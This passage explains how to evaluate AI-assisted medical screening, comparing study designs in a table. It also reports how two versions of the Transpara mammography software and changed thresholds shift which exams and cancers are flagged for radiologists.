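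Episodic review can work if the sample is random and large enough. If the acne app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors would review 100. If they found no errors in a month's sample, the error rate could again be as high as 3%. It would take 30 such months to lower that upper bound to 0.1%, but the pilot's agreement runs for 12 months.

A staged release comes closest to the final system, because by the last stage people are doing the job they would keep doing. But the doctors' job changes at each stage, so their record in approving prescriptions is only indirect evidence of how well they will audit prescriptions. The published plan also has no comparison group, so the pilot could show that serious harm is uncommon, but not whether patients do better or worse than they would with a dermatologist.

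### What each design can estimate

The table entries apply to large, well-run studies. "Old job" means the figure comes from people working without the handover system.

| Design | Do people do the changed job? | Machine's misses | Reviewers' errors | New system compared with the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective simulation | No | Yes, if outcomes are known | Old job only | Only if people's behavior stays the same |
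| Silent running | No | Yes, with audits or follow-up | Old job only | Only if people's behavior stays the same |
| Paired comparison | Partly | Those the other method finds | Those the other method finds | Detection and recalls, but not interval cancers |
| Observational rollout | Yes, for the system in use | Yes, with audits or follow-up | Yes, with follow-up | Yes, if the adjustment is right |
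| Randomized trial | Yes, for the system tested | Yes, with audits or follow-up | Yes, with follow-up | Yes |
| Staged release | Yes, by the last stage | Yes, with audits | Yes, with independent checks | No, without a comparison group |

Similarly, for workload, a simulation can count the cases that people would no longer see, but only a study of people doing the changed job can measure how long the remaining cases take.

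### New versions and new thresholds

Each of these results is specific to one version of the software at one threshold. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI and in Córdoba, on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. The exams included 737 cancers that radiologists had found and 200 interval cancers.

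| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with scores of 1 to 7 | 68% | 68% |
| Cancers found by radiologists, scored 1 to 7 | 32 | 10 |
| Cancers found by radiologists, scored 10 | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers scored 10 | 90 | 89 |
| Healthy women recalled by radiologists, scored 10 | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better by most of these measures. Under a rule that clears exams with scores of 1 to 7, it would have cleared 10 of the cancers that radiologists found, compared with 32 for the old version. The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89, but 24 cancers lost that score and 23 others gained it. Under MASAI's rule, which gives two readers only to exams with the top score, nearly a quarter of the women with interval cancers would have had a different number of readers.

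The last row shows a possible drawback. Among healthy women whom radiologists had wrongly recalled, 24% more now have the top score. Radiologists who see that score might be more likely to recall such women, or they might dismiss it. The stored readings can't show which would happen, because the radiologists who made them worked without the software.

Changing the threshold has much the same effect as changing the version, since it alters which cases people receive and how common cancer is among them. Even with a fixed threshold, the share of cases flagged can change. GEMINI used a threshold chosen from older exams at the same center, and the AI had flagged 13.0% of those exams. During the study it flagged 14.6%, possibly because the mammography machines' software had changed. The vendor had recommended recalibrating beforehand, but the researchers didn't have time.

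An evaluator can check the machine's part of a new version within weeks by running it on stored exams, as Larsen and colleagues did. But checking the people's part takes a new study, and the version may be obsolete before that study finishes. PRAIM's AI models changed three times while the study was running. Transpara 2.1 came into clinical use in December 2024, two years after the last woman joined MASAI and more than a year before Gommers and colleagues could publish the trial's results on interval cancers.
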